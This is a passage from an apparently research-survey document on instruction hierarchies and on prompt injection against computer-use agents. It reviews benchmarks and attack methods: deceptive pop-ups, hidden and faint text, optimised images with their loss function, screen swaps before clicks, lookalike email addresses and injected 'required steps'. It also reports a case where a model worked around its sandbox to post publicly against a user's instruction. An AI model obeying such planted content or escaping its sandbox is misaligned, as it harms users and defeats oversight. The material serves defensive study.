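McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, compared 32 model configurations on conflicts of both kinds in *IH-BENCHMARK*. They ran each model five times on each of 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 contain a conflict and 365 are harmless controls. In the tool scenarios, the user gives an ordinary task and the conflicting instruction arrives in an email, web page, file or similar tool result. Some scenarios use simulated agents for coding, retail and health support, whose actions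 have lasting effects within the scenario.

The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked requirement. The last two columns split the user-over-tool results by type of planted instruction. "Format" instructions are meant to change the language or layout of the answer, and "disclosure" instructions are meant to extract information.

| Model | System over user | User over tool | Format | Disclosure |
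|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 38.0 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.3 |

These results are the best reason to take training seriously. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the tool conflicts in any of its runs, and GPT 5.4 made few. Blanket refusal probably doesn't explain the scores, because models on average completed 98.3% of the harmless tool controls. Even without a system-level warning about untrusted tool output, Opus scored 100% and GPT 5.4 scored 93.7%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% without a warning to 88.9% with a detailed one, so a developer can supply much of the protection that some models lack by default.

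A comparison of finished models can't show how much of this is due to training on the hierarchy, since the models also differ in size and general ability. The before-and-after results for GPT-5-Mini are better evidence of the training's effect. OpenAI also reports that compliance with the whole Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that respect for the chain of command was among the areas that improved.

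Still, McCauley and colleagues built their attacks from fixed templates with four styles of delivery. A score of 100% means the model resisted those templates, but an attacker could write others. Attack success rates on agents, which a later section covers, depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. The benchmark also delivers its tool content as text, so it doesn't test how the same models rank instructions they read from a screenshot.

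### Three places where compliance breaks

When a model follows the wrong instruction, the cause may be any of several errors. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at NVIDIA, separate three:

- The model fails to identify a relevant instruction, perhaps because it is far back in the context.
- It identifies the instructions but ranks them wrongly, or misses that they conflict.
- It reaches the right decision in its reasoning and then produces a response that violates it.

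Role confusion would belong under the second heading, since it leads the model to attribute an instruction to the wrong source.

Kariyappa and Suh took conflicting system and user instructions from an existing benchmark and inserted zero, four or eight harmless rounds of conversation between them. They tested three models and used an automated evaluator to find the earliest error in each model's reasoning. Longer conversations generally led to more violations, especially of rules about form, such as a required number of bullet points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at first failed mostly by ranking the instructions wrongly, but in longer conversations it increasingly failed to recall the system instruction at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different weakness on safety tasks, where it mostly reached the right decision but didn't carry it out.

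In one example of that last failure, the system prompt forbade the model to reveal a secret access code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the response must not contain the access code, then wrote pseudocode that included it.

The diagnosis relies on the model's written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge may not always match what the model computes. Even so, the three errors call for different remedies. More training on how to rank sources would do little for a model that has lost track of the user's instruction. This matters for computer-use agents because every screenshot and tool result pushes the user's request further back in the context. The experiment inserted rounds of ordinary chat, so the size of the effect on a long desktop task is unknown.

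Models are better at detecting a conflict between instructions when that is their only task. In a small test with Gemma-4-31B-IT, the system prompt required English and the user later asked for French. Compliance fell from 61.7% with one inserted round to zero with eight. Yet the model detected the conflict almost perfectly when asked to look for one. The researchers used this ability to build monitors that check the context or review a draft response. On GPT-5.3, monitoring cut violations by 86% under fixed attacks but by only 45% when the attacks adapted.

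### More than four ranks

A four-level ranking puts everything on a web page at the same level, so it cannot rank the shop's field labels above the customer's review. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can handle finer distinctions. They tagged individual instructions with privilege numbers and told the model that instructions with lower numbers take priority.

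Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. About half are small programming problems with conflicting style rules, such as tabs against spaces, and the rest come from realistic instructions for 46 agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models, at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%.

These figures make the models look worse at ranking than they are. A task counts as passed only if the response satisfies every winning instruction, and a typical programming task has six of those plus tests of whether the code works. A model that met each of these seven conditions 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 48% of tasks. The drop in accuracy as levels and conflicts increase is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues went from six levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of winning instructions constant, accuracy fell by between 6.8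 and 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The test can't separate the effects of levels and conflicts because both increased together.

Scores also depended on how the researchers wrote the ranks, although they shouldn't have. When the researchers switched to a format in which larger numbers win, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Small changes to the numbers that kept their order flipped the outcome of at least 8% of tasks for five of six models. GPT-5.4's score rose with more reasoning, from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at high effort.

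None of these conflicts came from an attacker, and the researchers supplied the correct ranks. On a real screen, the harness would have to determine where each piece of content came from before it could assign ranks.

### When the ranking inverts

If tool output ranks lowest, a developer who has to give a model untrusted text might present it as the result of a made-up tool call. Gros and Gleave, of FAR.AI, tested this idea on language models used as judges. In one task, the judge receives a school mathematics problem, the reference answer and a candidate's answer, and decides whether the candidate's answer is correct. The attacker submits text with no solution and tries to get it judged correct.

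The researchers compared layouts with and without the invented tool call on seven models and three judging tasks. Three other models searched for attacks on each combination, with six runs each, and the researchers tested the best attack from every run on new questions. The tool layout, which they had expected to help, was clearly worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly better in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

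The mathematics task accounts for 17 of the 29. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 43% of the time when everything was in one user message and 91% when the answer came as a tool result. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 28% and 60%. A warning in the system prompt that the answer might be manipulative reduced GPT-5.4's rate to 2% in the single-message layout, but with a similar warning the rate was still 63% in the tool layout. The lowest-ranked channel had the most influence, the reverse of what the hierarchy prescribes. On the other two tasks, results were mixed, and much of the evidence for inversion came from Qwen3-8b, the weakest model.

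Gros and Gleave conjecture that models learn to trust tool output during training. Search results and program outputs are usually better evidence about the world than the user's memory, so a model that sees many successful tool calls may come to treat what tools return as true. The attacks that worked fit this explanation. Many claimed that someone had already verified the answer or that it matched the reference, which would be more believable coming from a tool. Role confusion alone would explain why moving text into a tool result doesn't help, but not obviously why it makes things worse.

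The conjecture is plausible but untested. The researchers didn't vary anyone's training data, and many successful attacks also impersonated an authority, which has little to do with facts. The position of the answer may also contribute, since the candidate's answer comes last in the tool layout but before the request for a verdict in the one-message layout. Position can't fully explain the result, because Haiku also did much worse with the tool layout than with a layout that moved the judge's instructions to the system prompt. A better test would compare a false claim of verification with a bare command in both channels. If training has taught models to treat tool output as true, the tool channel should strengthen the false claim much more than the command.

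Reasoning reduced the problem when Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini. With medium reasoning, attacks in the tool layout succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 97% under the default setting. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a simple attack on GPT-4o-mini with a dummy tool succeeded only 1% of the time. Inversion therefore depends on the model, task and settings. It is still a warning for computer-use agents, because ranking a source low does not guarantee that it will have little influence.

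### What a ranking cannot settle

Gros and Gleave suggest that a message's role has to indicate both where the text came from and how far to trust it. The hierarchy covers authority but not reliability. For example, a false price contains no instruction, so it never enters the set $\mathcal{I}(C)$ and the model has nothing to drop.

The ranking also doesn't determine when a user has given authority to someone else's text. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email that asks when a company will release its next model. If the user asked for a summary of new emails, the agent should report the question, but if the user asked it to reply to them, the agent should treat the question as a request to answer. Their example includes a system prompt that forbids sharing project details with outsiders, so the hierarchy still gives a clear result. Without such a prompt, the agent would have to judge how much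 the user meant to delegate.

One possible remedy is to mark each tool result to show whether the model may carry out instructions in it. Gros and Gleave propose distinguishing "executable" results, such as a to-do list that the user wants completed, from "non-executable" ones, such as an answer awaiting a grade. But the harness can't always choose the mark in advance, since one inbox may contain both a colleague's reasonable request and a stranger's attempt to exploit the same permission.

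OpenAI's latest revision relies more on the model's judgement here. It adds guidance on using context to understand what people intend and makes controlling side effects a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

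## Deceptive content in the interface

The instruction hierarchy deals with conflicting instructions, but a button isn't an instruction. If a user asks the agent to save a product page, the agent has to find something that looks like a Save button and click it. An attacker who can draw a second Save button, or swap what lies under the first, can misdirect the click without contradicting the user.

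Deceptive content can reach the agent through different forms of observation, and it can affect the agent's choice of action or the grounding of that action.

| Method | What carries it | What it alters | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation control or pop-up | Screenshot, and often the accessibility tree | Usually the choice of action, sometimes the grounding | A box, anywhere from obviously suspicious to quite ordinary |
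| Text hidden in the accessibility tree | Accessibility tree only | The choice of action | Nothing |
| Faint text, or a control behind a phone's camera | Screenshot | The choice of action | Little or nothing |
| Optimised image | Screenshot | The choice of action, in tests so far | An ordinary picture |
| Change after the screenshot | Nothing, since the observation is out of date | Neither; the click lands on something new | Sometimes a sudden change, sometimes nothing |

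An attacker who can alter the screenshot file itself does not need any of these methods. A later section covers this as a case of compromised tool output.

### Pop-ups

In an early study, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (ACL 2025), Zhang, Yu and Yang drew clickable boxes on agents' screens and counted how often the agents clicked them. They used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some received only screenshots, while others received the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered tags on the interface elements.

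Each pop-up contained a phrase matching the user's request, an instruction to click in a particular place, and an imitation "OK" button. For agents that read the accessibility tree, the pop-up also had a deceptive description in the tree. The attack success rate, meaning the share of steps with a pop-up on the screen in which the agent clicked it, averaged 86% and was at least 62% for every model in every setting. On the desktop benchmark, no agent completed more than 10% of its tasks under attack. An experienced computer user would generally have recognised the pop-ups and ignored them.

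These figures are for attacks in which the attacker knows what the user asked for. The researchers varied the attacker's knowledge and other conditions in tests of GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the web. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Condition | Desktop, screenshot | Desktop, tags and tree | Web, tags and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
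| Box without any text | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Attacker guesses the user's request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| "Advertisement" in place of "OK" | 66.5 | 77.9 | 56.7 |
| System prompt: ignore pop-ups | 95.9 | 93.4 | 60.3 |
| System prompt: ignore pop-ups and on-screen clicking instructions | 52.0 | 72.3 | 60.2 |

Agents hardly ever clicked the empty box, which shows that the text causes the clicks. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that the models couldn't tell a pop-up from the rest of the interface, in which case they couldn't have applied a rule about pop-ups. The more specific warning helped the screenshot agent most, but an agent that followed it strictly would also ignore the genuine instructions in an installation wizard.

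Repeating the warning at every step worked much better when measured per step. With GPT-4 Turbo working from desktop screenshots, the attack's success rate fell to 5.9% of steps. The agent still clicked a pop-up at some point in 32% of tasks, because a task with many steps gives the attacker many chances. It also completed only 8% of its tasks, compared with 18% without an attack.

Most of the successful pop-ups changed the agent's choice of action. In about nine out of ten successful desktop attacks that the researchers read, the agent's written reasoning mentioned the click location given in the pop-up. In some cases, the reasoning was right but the click was wrong. One agent wrote that it would click the departure field on an airline's website, then requested a click at the location given in the pop-up. The same failure occurs in the example of the advertisement on Bob's page. An attack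 on CaMeL-CUA, a security design described in a later section, also works through grounding.

### From a click to a consequence

Zhang, Yu and Yang discarded the clicks on their pop-ups, so the clicks had no effect. In *VPI-Bench*, however, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects of attacks. They wrote 306 test cases and built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, where the attacker's text appears in a pop-up, and of Messenger and an email client, where it appears in a message or email. The text gives the agent a second task, such as deleting a file or uploading a private document. A person could easily spot it on the screen, but the scenario assumes that the user has left the agent to work alone.

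On the three pop-up sites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's task in 17% to 37% of cases when it ran in Anthropic's desktop harness. The same model did so in 97% to 100% of cases in Browser Use, an open-source harness that supplies page elements as well as images. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the difference. Their Messenger results make this doubtful, because there the model carried out the attacker's task more often in Anthropic's harness (46%) than in Browser Use (17%). The two harnesses also ran different test cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defences.

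A defensive system prompt again had no reliable effect, lowering the rates for some combinations of model and site and raising them for others. The user's task mattered far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's job in 96.7% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so a request to send another looks plausible. The same explanation fits the drop in the pop-up study when the attacker had to guess the user's request.

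### Newer models

Most of those models are now old, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that the success rate of attacks on its browser agent fell from double digits to about 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. It also cites TRAP, a benchmark of attacks that try to redirect web agents, in which attacks succeeded 25% of the time on average across six models, with rates of 13% for GPT-5 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that used a button were up to 3.5 times as effective as those that used a hyperlink, so the appearance of a control, as well as its wording, seems to influence agents.

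*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested more recent models in OpenClaw, an agent that can take messages from a chat service and wraps untrusted ones in warnings. After long automated optimisation, text-only attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and never against GPT-5.5. Attacks that combined text with an image succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% against GPT-5.5. This suggests that resistance to text-only attacks may not extend to attacks that include images. But the images arrived as chat messages, and the agent wasn't choosing clicks from screenshots, so these are not success rates for a computer-use agent.

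Most of these attacks include a visible command, which a model can learn to recognise. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests a harder case. Its six pop-ups look like routine requests, including sign-in and permission prompts, and only the button's destination is harmful. The benchmark places them on screenshots of ten real websites and varies the destination separately from the wording. A filter looking for planted instructions on the screen would find very little, and a careful person could also be fooled.

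### What the agent sees and the user doesn't

A user who supervises an agent normally assumes that both see the same screen. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, built attacks on phone agents that break this assumption. The attacker is an app's publisher, who adds fixed deceptive content before release without knowing what users will later ask. The content is therefore first-party, so a defence that trusts the app's own interface would let it through.

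For agents that read text descriptions, the researchers added tiny transparent controls with readable labels and inserted false warnings into the descriptions of real controls, neither of which changes what a person sees. For agents that use screenshots, they placed decoy buttons where the phone's front camera blocks the display, because a screenshot can still include those pixels. They also used text whose colour differs from the background by only 12 levels out of 255. A screenshot preserves this difference, so a model may read the text even though people rarely notice it.

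Li, Geng and colleagues tested the attack on five agent frameworks, with up to three models each, across 546 tasks in 13 apps. They did not evaluate it on the tasks they had used to develop it. The attack succeeded if the agent selected the decoy. When they altered the agent's observation directly, it chose the decoy as its first action in 77.4% of tasks. When they built the changes into working apps, it clicked the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of tasks. AppAgent, the only framework that relied solely on vision, did so in more than 80% of the original benchmark tasks. The models were GPT-4o and two smaller ones, Qwen3.5-Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

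Of 195 participants, 186 looked at screenshots containing the faint text and nine used the app on their own phones. None noticed the text without help. After the researchers pointed out where to look, 37.1% of the screenshot group still couldn't see it. Having the user approve each step would not protect against this unless the approval prompt showed what the agent had read as well as what it planned to do.

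The most effective deceptions were false claims about the app's state, such as that a feature is locked until the user completes some step. Used alone, they misled agents in 42.3% of cases on average, compared with 11.7% for content that merely recommended the decoy. More reasoning made agents easier to mislead. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate on tasks that the app supports rose from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that when the model reasons for longer, it keeps returning to the planted claim as evidence. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the judges in the previous section, where it made attacks less successful. One possible reason is that a false statement about the app creates no conflict of authority for the model to notice, and careful reasoning from a false premise still leads to the wrong action.

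Blurring or shrinking the screenshot could remove faint text, and the researchers' logs suggest that small models often missed it for this reason. Doing so would also make small, legitimate text harder to read.

### Optimised images

An attacker can also alter a picture so that a model responds to it as if it contained a command, even though it has no readable text. The usual method is to repeatedly adjust the pixels of an ordinary photograph, using the model's gradients to make the attacker's chosen output more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, point out that earlier tests kept the picture in much the same place and surroundings. On a real shopping site, rankings and advertisements move the picture around.

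They trained their images on thousands of simulated pages with varying layouts, and added a term to the objective that draws the model's attention to the picture:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(a, \hat{a}) + \lambda\,\frac{\bar{A}_{\mathrm{out}}}{\bar{A}_{\mathrm{in}}}$$

The first part falls as the agent's output $a$ approaches the attacker's target $\hat{a}$, here a command to open a particular web address. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, uses $\bar{A}_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\bar{A}_{\mathrm{out}}$, the average attention inside and outside the picture. A person browsing the page is meant to see a normal product photo or post cover.

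On varying pages, the two older methods succeeded between 4% and 11% of the time, averaged over six imitation websites. The new method reached between 16.6% and 50.1%, depending on the model. All four models were open-weight, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the attacker needed full access to them. Images made for one model sometimes worked on closely related models, with success rates of 14% and 19% in two examples. They never transferred between LLaVA and the three Qwen models. The threat is therefore more immediate for agents built on popular open models than for agents built on closed ones.

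The main test counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the exact target command. *AgentHijack* (2026), which studies similar image patches on computer-use agents, separates this from whether the output is an action the agent can perform and whether the intended harm occurs. Success rates on these three measures could differ widely, since a harness may reject a malformed command or the action may fail.

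### When the screen changes before the click

An agent can read a genuine screen correctly, choose the right action and the right coordinates, and still click the wrong thing. The model takes time to respond, and the screen can change while it does. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the harness takes the screenshot at $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and performs the click at $T_{\mathrm{act}}$, the gap is

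$$\Delta = T_{\mathrm{act}} - T_{\mathrm{obs}}$$

and the attack succeeds when the point $c$ belongs to the intended element $e^*$ at $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but to the attacker's element $e_A$ at $T_{\mathrm{act}}$.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds over ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. He then tested three classes of attack, each of which changed the screen one second after the screenshot:

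- *Overlays.* A new window appears on the desktop. A full-screen window caught 66.7% of Claude's clicks, while a corner banner and a warning dialog caught none.
- *Window swaps.* A hidden window comes to the front over the button that the agent is about to click. This caught all 45 of Claude's clicks, 57.8% of GPT-4o's and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. Xu had positioned the window for Claude, and the other models aimed slightly lower.
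- *Changes inside a web page.* An invisible layer covers the page and redirects the click. This worked in 91% to 100% of trials on all three models.

In the last case, a person watching would see nothing unusual either. Xu assumes that the attacker can run programs in the user's desktop session, and such an attacker could do plenty of damage without the agent. But the underlying problem can also arise without such an attacker, because a web page's own scripts can change the page at any moment, and an advertisement that loads late can push a button down the page just as the agent clicks.

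Xu's defence takes a second screenshot immediately before each click and compares it with the first. It cancels the click if the 160-by-160-pixel square around the target scores below 0.92 for structural similarity, if more than 0.2% of the remaining pixels have changed, or if a new window has a suspicious title. The check takes less than a tenth of a second. In the trials with Claude, it stopped all 180 overlays and window swaps. It stopped only one of 45 changes inside a web page, and only because an unrelated animation happened to trigger it. Screenshots don't show where a button leads, so Xu proposes that a future version also compare the page's underlying structure.

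The defence raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Less than 0.04% of the screen changed in those trials. The corner banner in the attack trials changed 1.1% of the screen, so a genuine notification of the same size would also cancel a click, as would a video or a moving advertisement. An agent on a busy website might have to restart its step repeatedly.

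### Ordinary banners and manipulative design

Commercial websites divert agents even when no one intends an attack. Many use dark patterns, designs that steer visitors towards choices they didn't intend, such as a subscription box that is already ticked. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 live consumer sites and gave shopping, booking and similar tasks to five agents and 29 people. The inserted designs were realistic enough that 25 of the 29 people thought they were part of the original sites.

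People avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%. People and agents alike did well against emotional pressure and fake popularity, and badly against designs that depend on a visitor overlooking something. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, ran in two harnesses that gave it different observations. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which the person or agent avoided the pattern.

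| | Pop-up ad | Disguised ad | Preselected option | Trick wording | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.2 | 60.0 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 17.6 |
| Claude, screenshot and HTML | 93.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 52.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude, screenshot only | 65.5 | 83.9 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 9.4 |

With access to the page's elements, Claude was better at dismissing pop-ups and worse at recognising disguised advertisements. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues examined the recordings and found a likely reason for each difference. Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see in the image but appeared in the list of elements. With some disguised advertisements, the harness outlined the fake button but not the small "Advertisement" label above it, so the button looked like part of the site. These differences are only suggestive, because the harnesses differ in other ways and no comparison between two agents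 on a single pattern was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

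## Instructions and false values in retrieved text

Unlike a deceptive button, which has to look like part of the interface, an email or forum post needs no disguise, because the user has often asked the agent to read it. The writer can use it to give the agent a command, claim that the task requires a harmful step, or supply false information.

### From an email to an action

Suppose Bob, the shop manager, asks his agent to send the quarterly sales report to his accountant, Dana, at the address in her latest email. An attacker has written to Bob under Dana's name, from an address that differs from hers by one letter. The rest happens without the attacker:

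1. The agent opens the email program. The harness returns a screenshot with the attacker's message at the top, since it is the newest.
2. The agent opens the message, and the sender's address enters the model's context with the same tool-result label as the rest of the screen.
3. The model needs an address for Dana and finds one.
4. The agent types the address into a new message, attaches the report and clicks Send.

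Bob asked for every one of these actions. The body of the attacker's message could be a harmless note about holiday dates. In this attack, called value substitution, the attacker replaces a fact the task needs and does not have to issue a separate command.

The attacker could also have put a command in the message. One version might tell AI assistants to delete the shop's customer records. Another might say that Dana's firm can accept the report only after the sender shares the folder containing the shop's bank statements.

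A well-trained model has good reason to reject the deletion. Bob didn't mention customer records, and deleting them doesn't help get a report to an accountant. The command's source also has no authority to expand his request.

The request for the folder is harder to reject because real tasks have unstated steps. A user who asks an agent to install a program has in effect agreed to the libraries it depends on, even if he has never heard of them. Whether sharing the folder is within the scope of Bob's request therefore depends on whether the accountant's firm needs it, and the attacker supplies that information. A model could reject all instructions in emails and still accept this email's claim about the firm's procedures.

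A filter for planted instructions would not remove the lookalike address or a false price, because neither contains a command. The agent has to type some address to obey Bob, and it takes this one to be Dana's. Restricting the format of what the agent may take from the email doesn't help. Seip and colleagues built test cases in which the false value has the same type as the true one, so a rule that allows only an email address lets the attacker's address through. Bob might also miss the difference if the agent asked him to approve the message. To catch the substitution, the agent has to compare the address with a source the attacker can't write to, such as Bob's address book. A later section covers the system that Seip and colleagues built to make such comparisons.

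Value substitution requires the attacker to guess which fact the agent will need, while the command to delete records could be tried on an agent doing almost anything. The guess is easy in a forum thread about installing a particular program, since most people who send an agent there want the same thing.

### Instructions the user wants followed

When a user asks the agent to follow a setup guide written by a stranger, the agent can treat the guide's text as instructions, but only for that task. It therefore has to judge which steps fall within the task. A step that loosens a security setting may be necessary, may reflect the author's bad habits, or may be an attack.

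Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes which source is entitled to direct an action from which text actually changes what the model does. A single pass or fail mark combines the two, although a source can have either entitlement or influence without the other. He also distinguishes issuing a command from quoting one. If Bob's bank sends him a warning that quotes a fraudulent message, an agent summarising the warning should report the quoted command without carrying it out. Refusing to read the email would also be a failure, but a test that counted only harmful actions would score it as a success. Reynolds offers 18 test items to diagnose such errors and doesn't claim that so small a set can rank models.

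Retrieved text can conflict with a user's instructions even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that was taking part in a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's code repository contains instructions for contributors to submit their results publicly on GitHub, and the model did that instead. The sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions.

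The repository's instruction was genuine, and an ordinary contributor would have been right to follow it. But the user had said "only", so the instruction had no authority over where this model could post. The model got this wrong even though it was an easy case for the instruction hierarchy.

OpenAI does not establish why. The model may have lost track of the restriction, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs and that training them to remember helped. It may also have treated the public submission as part of the job. Earlier models gave up on the submission when the sandbox blocked it, so they too may have been inclined to follow the repository but not persistent enough to do it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added monitoring that reviews whole runs rather than single actions, then restored limited access.

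### What people have planted on the web

Most planted instructions found so far on the public web are easy to reject. In the crawl described earlier, Khodayari and Acharya found that 99% of the instances are meant to replace the model's current task outright. More than half, 8,469 of about 15,400, are meant to make it produce garbage such as random numbers or endless repetition. The categories overlap, and 4,093 instances are instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, while 3,096 are meant to make automated visitors reveal themselves. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets or system prompts, and 157 are meant to get a damaging command executed.

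Traps left by strangers in comment sections are also uncommon in these data. Site operators had placed about 81% of the 12,075 instances that came from the crawl itself, not from targeted searches of two other databases. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements on someone else's platform, accounted for nearly 18%. Comments and similar user posts accounted for only 220 instances, on 127 pages.

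These numbers are weak evidence about the more difficult attacks. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand. This method misses a forum post that recommends the wrong package or a lookalike email address, because neither contains such a phrase. It could also miss a polite claim that the task requires one more step. The crawl covers only public pages, so it leaves out inboxes, private chats and shared documents, where an attacker can target a particular person.

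Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether the planted instructions work, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. This is some reason to prefer structured observations to plain text, at least against crude attacks. The models only wrote summaries, so the trials don't show what an agent able to click would have done.

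### Partial and complete success

Researchers have to build harder attacks themselves to measure them. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticized existing tests for web agents, saying they used unrealistic scenarios, gave the attacker too much power or examined single steps in isolation. They placed simple, human-written injections in working copies of websites and let agents carry out whole tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue in a software project, and the attacker has written the issue's description.

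The attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". These failures keep the harm small, but a more competent agent that was equally susceptible would cause more.

Later papers have sometimes dropped the distinction between partial and complete successes. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for example, cites the benchmark as showing attack success rates of 16% to 86%, although the upper figure counts partial successes.

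The benchmark may also understate how susceptible agents are. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the requested comment without reading the issue description. An agent that skipped the attacker's text would look resistant to it. The paper instead uses a task in which the agent must read the description to decide which of two comments to post. It also gives the issues titles that fit their contents, since the original title was conspicuous.

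### An attack disguised as a required step

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested the second kind of attack from Bob's inbox, in which a harmful action is presented as part of the job. The agents work on a virtual Ubuntu desktop with a browser that opens copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. The user wants to install software, change a system setting or set up a project, using information on one of these sites. The attacker can write only where the site normally accepts text, and doesn't see the user's instruction. In the planted text, the attacker presents the harmful action as a required first step of the user's task, then gives the legitimate steps.

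The researchers paired nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals, giving 216 combinations. They wrote each in four versions, with a vague or detailed request from the user and with the attack in prose or code, for 864 cases. The attacker's goals are to steal files, damage or alter data, or disable a service. In the main test, the researchers started each agent on the page containing the attack, so that an agent too weak to find the page wouldn't count as secure. They ran every case three times and counted the attack as successful if a program found the harmful result after at least one run. A language model separately judged whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal.

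| Agent | Harmful goal achieved | Harmful goal attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general harness | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 30.9% | 47.8% |
| Operator, with a user who stops the attack when asked | 7.6% | 14.1% |

The two rows for Operator differ only in what happens when the agent asks for confirmation or its detector raises an alarm, so most of Operator's advantage depended on an attentive human.

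These agents, too, failed at some attacks because they weren't capable enough to complete them. None of them stole a file through the forum or the file-sharing service, although GPT-4o tried to in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the file-sharing cases. Attacks through the chat service tended to be the most successful. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a forum comment, and that sending a file is natural in a chat. Either explanation would make Bob's inbox a good place for an attack. The second fits Cao and colleagues' earlier result that Gemini was more likely to send an attacker's message when it was already answering emails.

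Liao and colleagues also tested the 50 cases with the highest attack success rates by letting agents begin at the normal starting point instead of directly on the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fallen for all 50 attacks when placed on the page. From the normal starting point, its rate dropped to 50%, mostly because it couldn't always reach the page or finish the harmful task. Newer models had less trouble with navigation. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the attack in 38 of the 46 cases with a recorded result, or 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in 25 of 50 cases and carried it out in the other 25.

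The 83% is alarming, but it comes from attacks chosen because they had worked on other agents, so it isn't an average over all 864 cases. It matters because old attacks worked better on a newer and more capable model, despite Anthropic's training against prompt injection. The result for Opus 4.6 is an improvement, but it is also a reason to be cautious about fixed tests, since the same model made no errors on the tool conflicts in McCauley and colleagues' benchmark.

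It is less certain whether the claim of necessity made these attacks work, because Liao and colleagues didn't compare it with the same command without an excuse.

### A competition with 464 attackers

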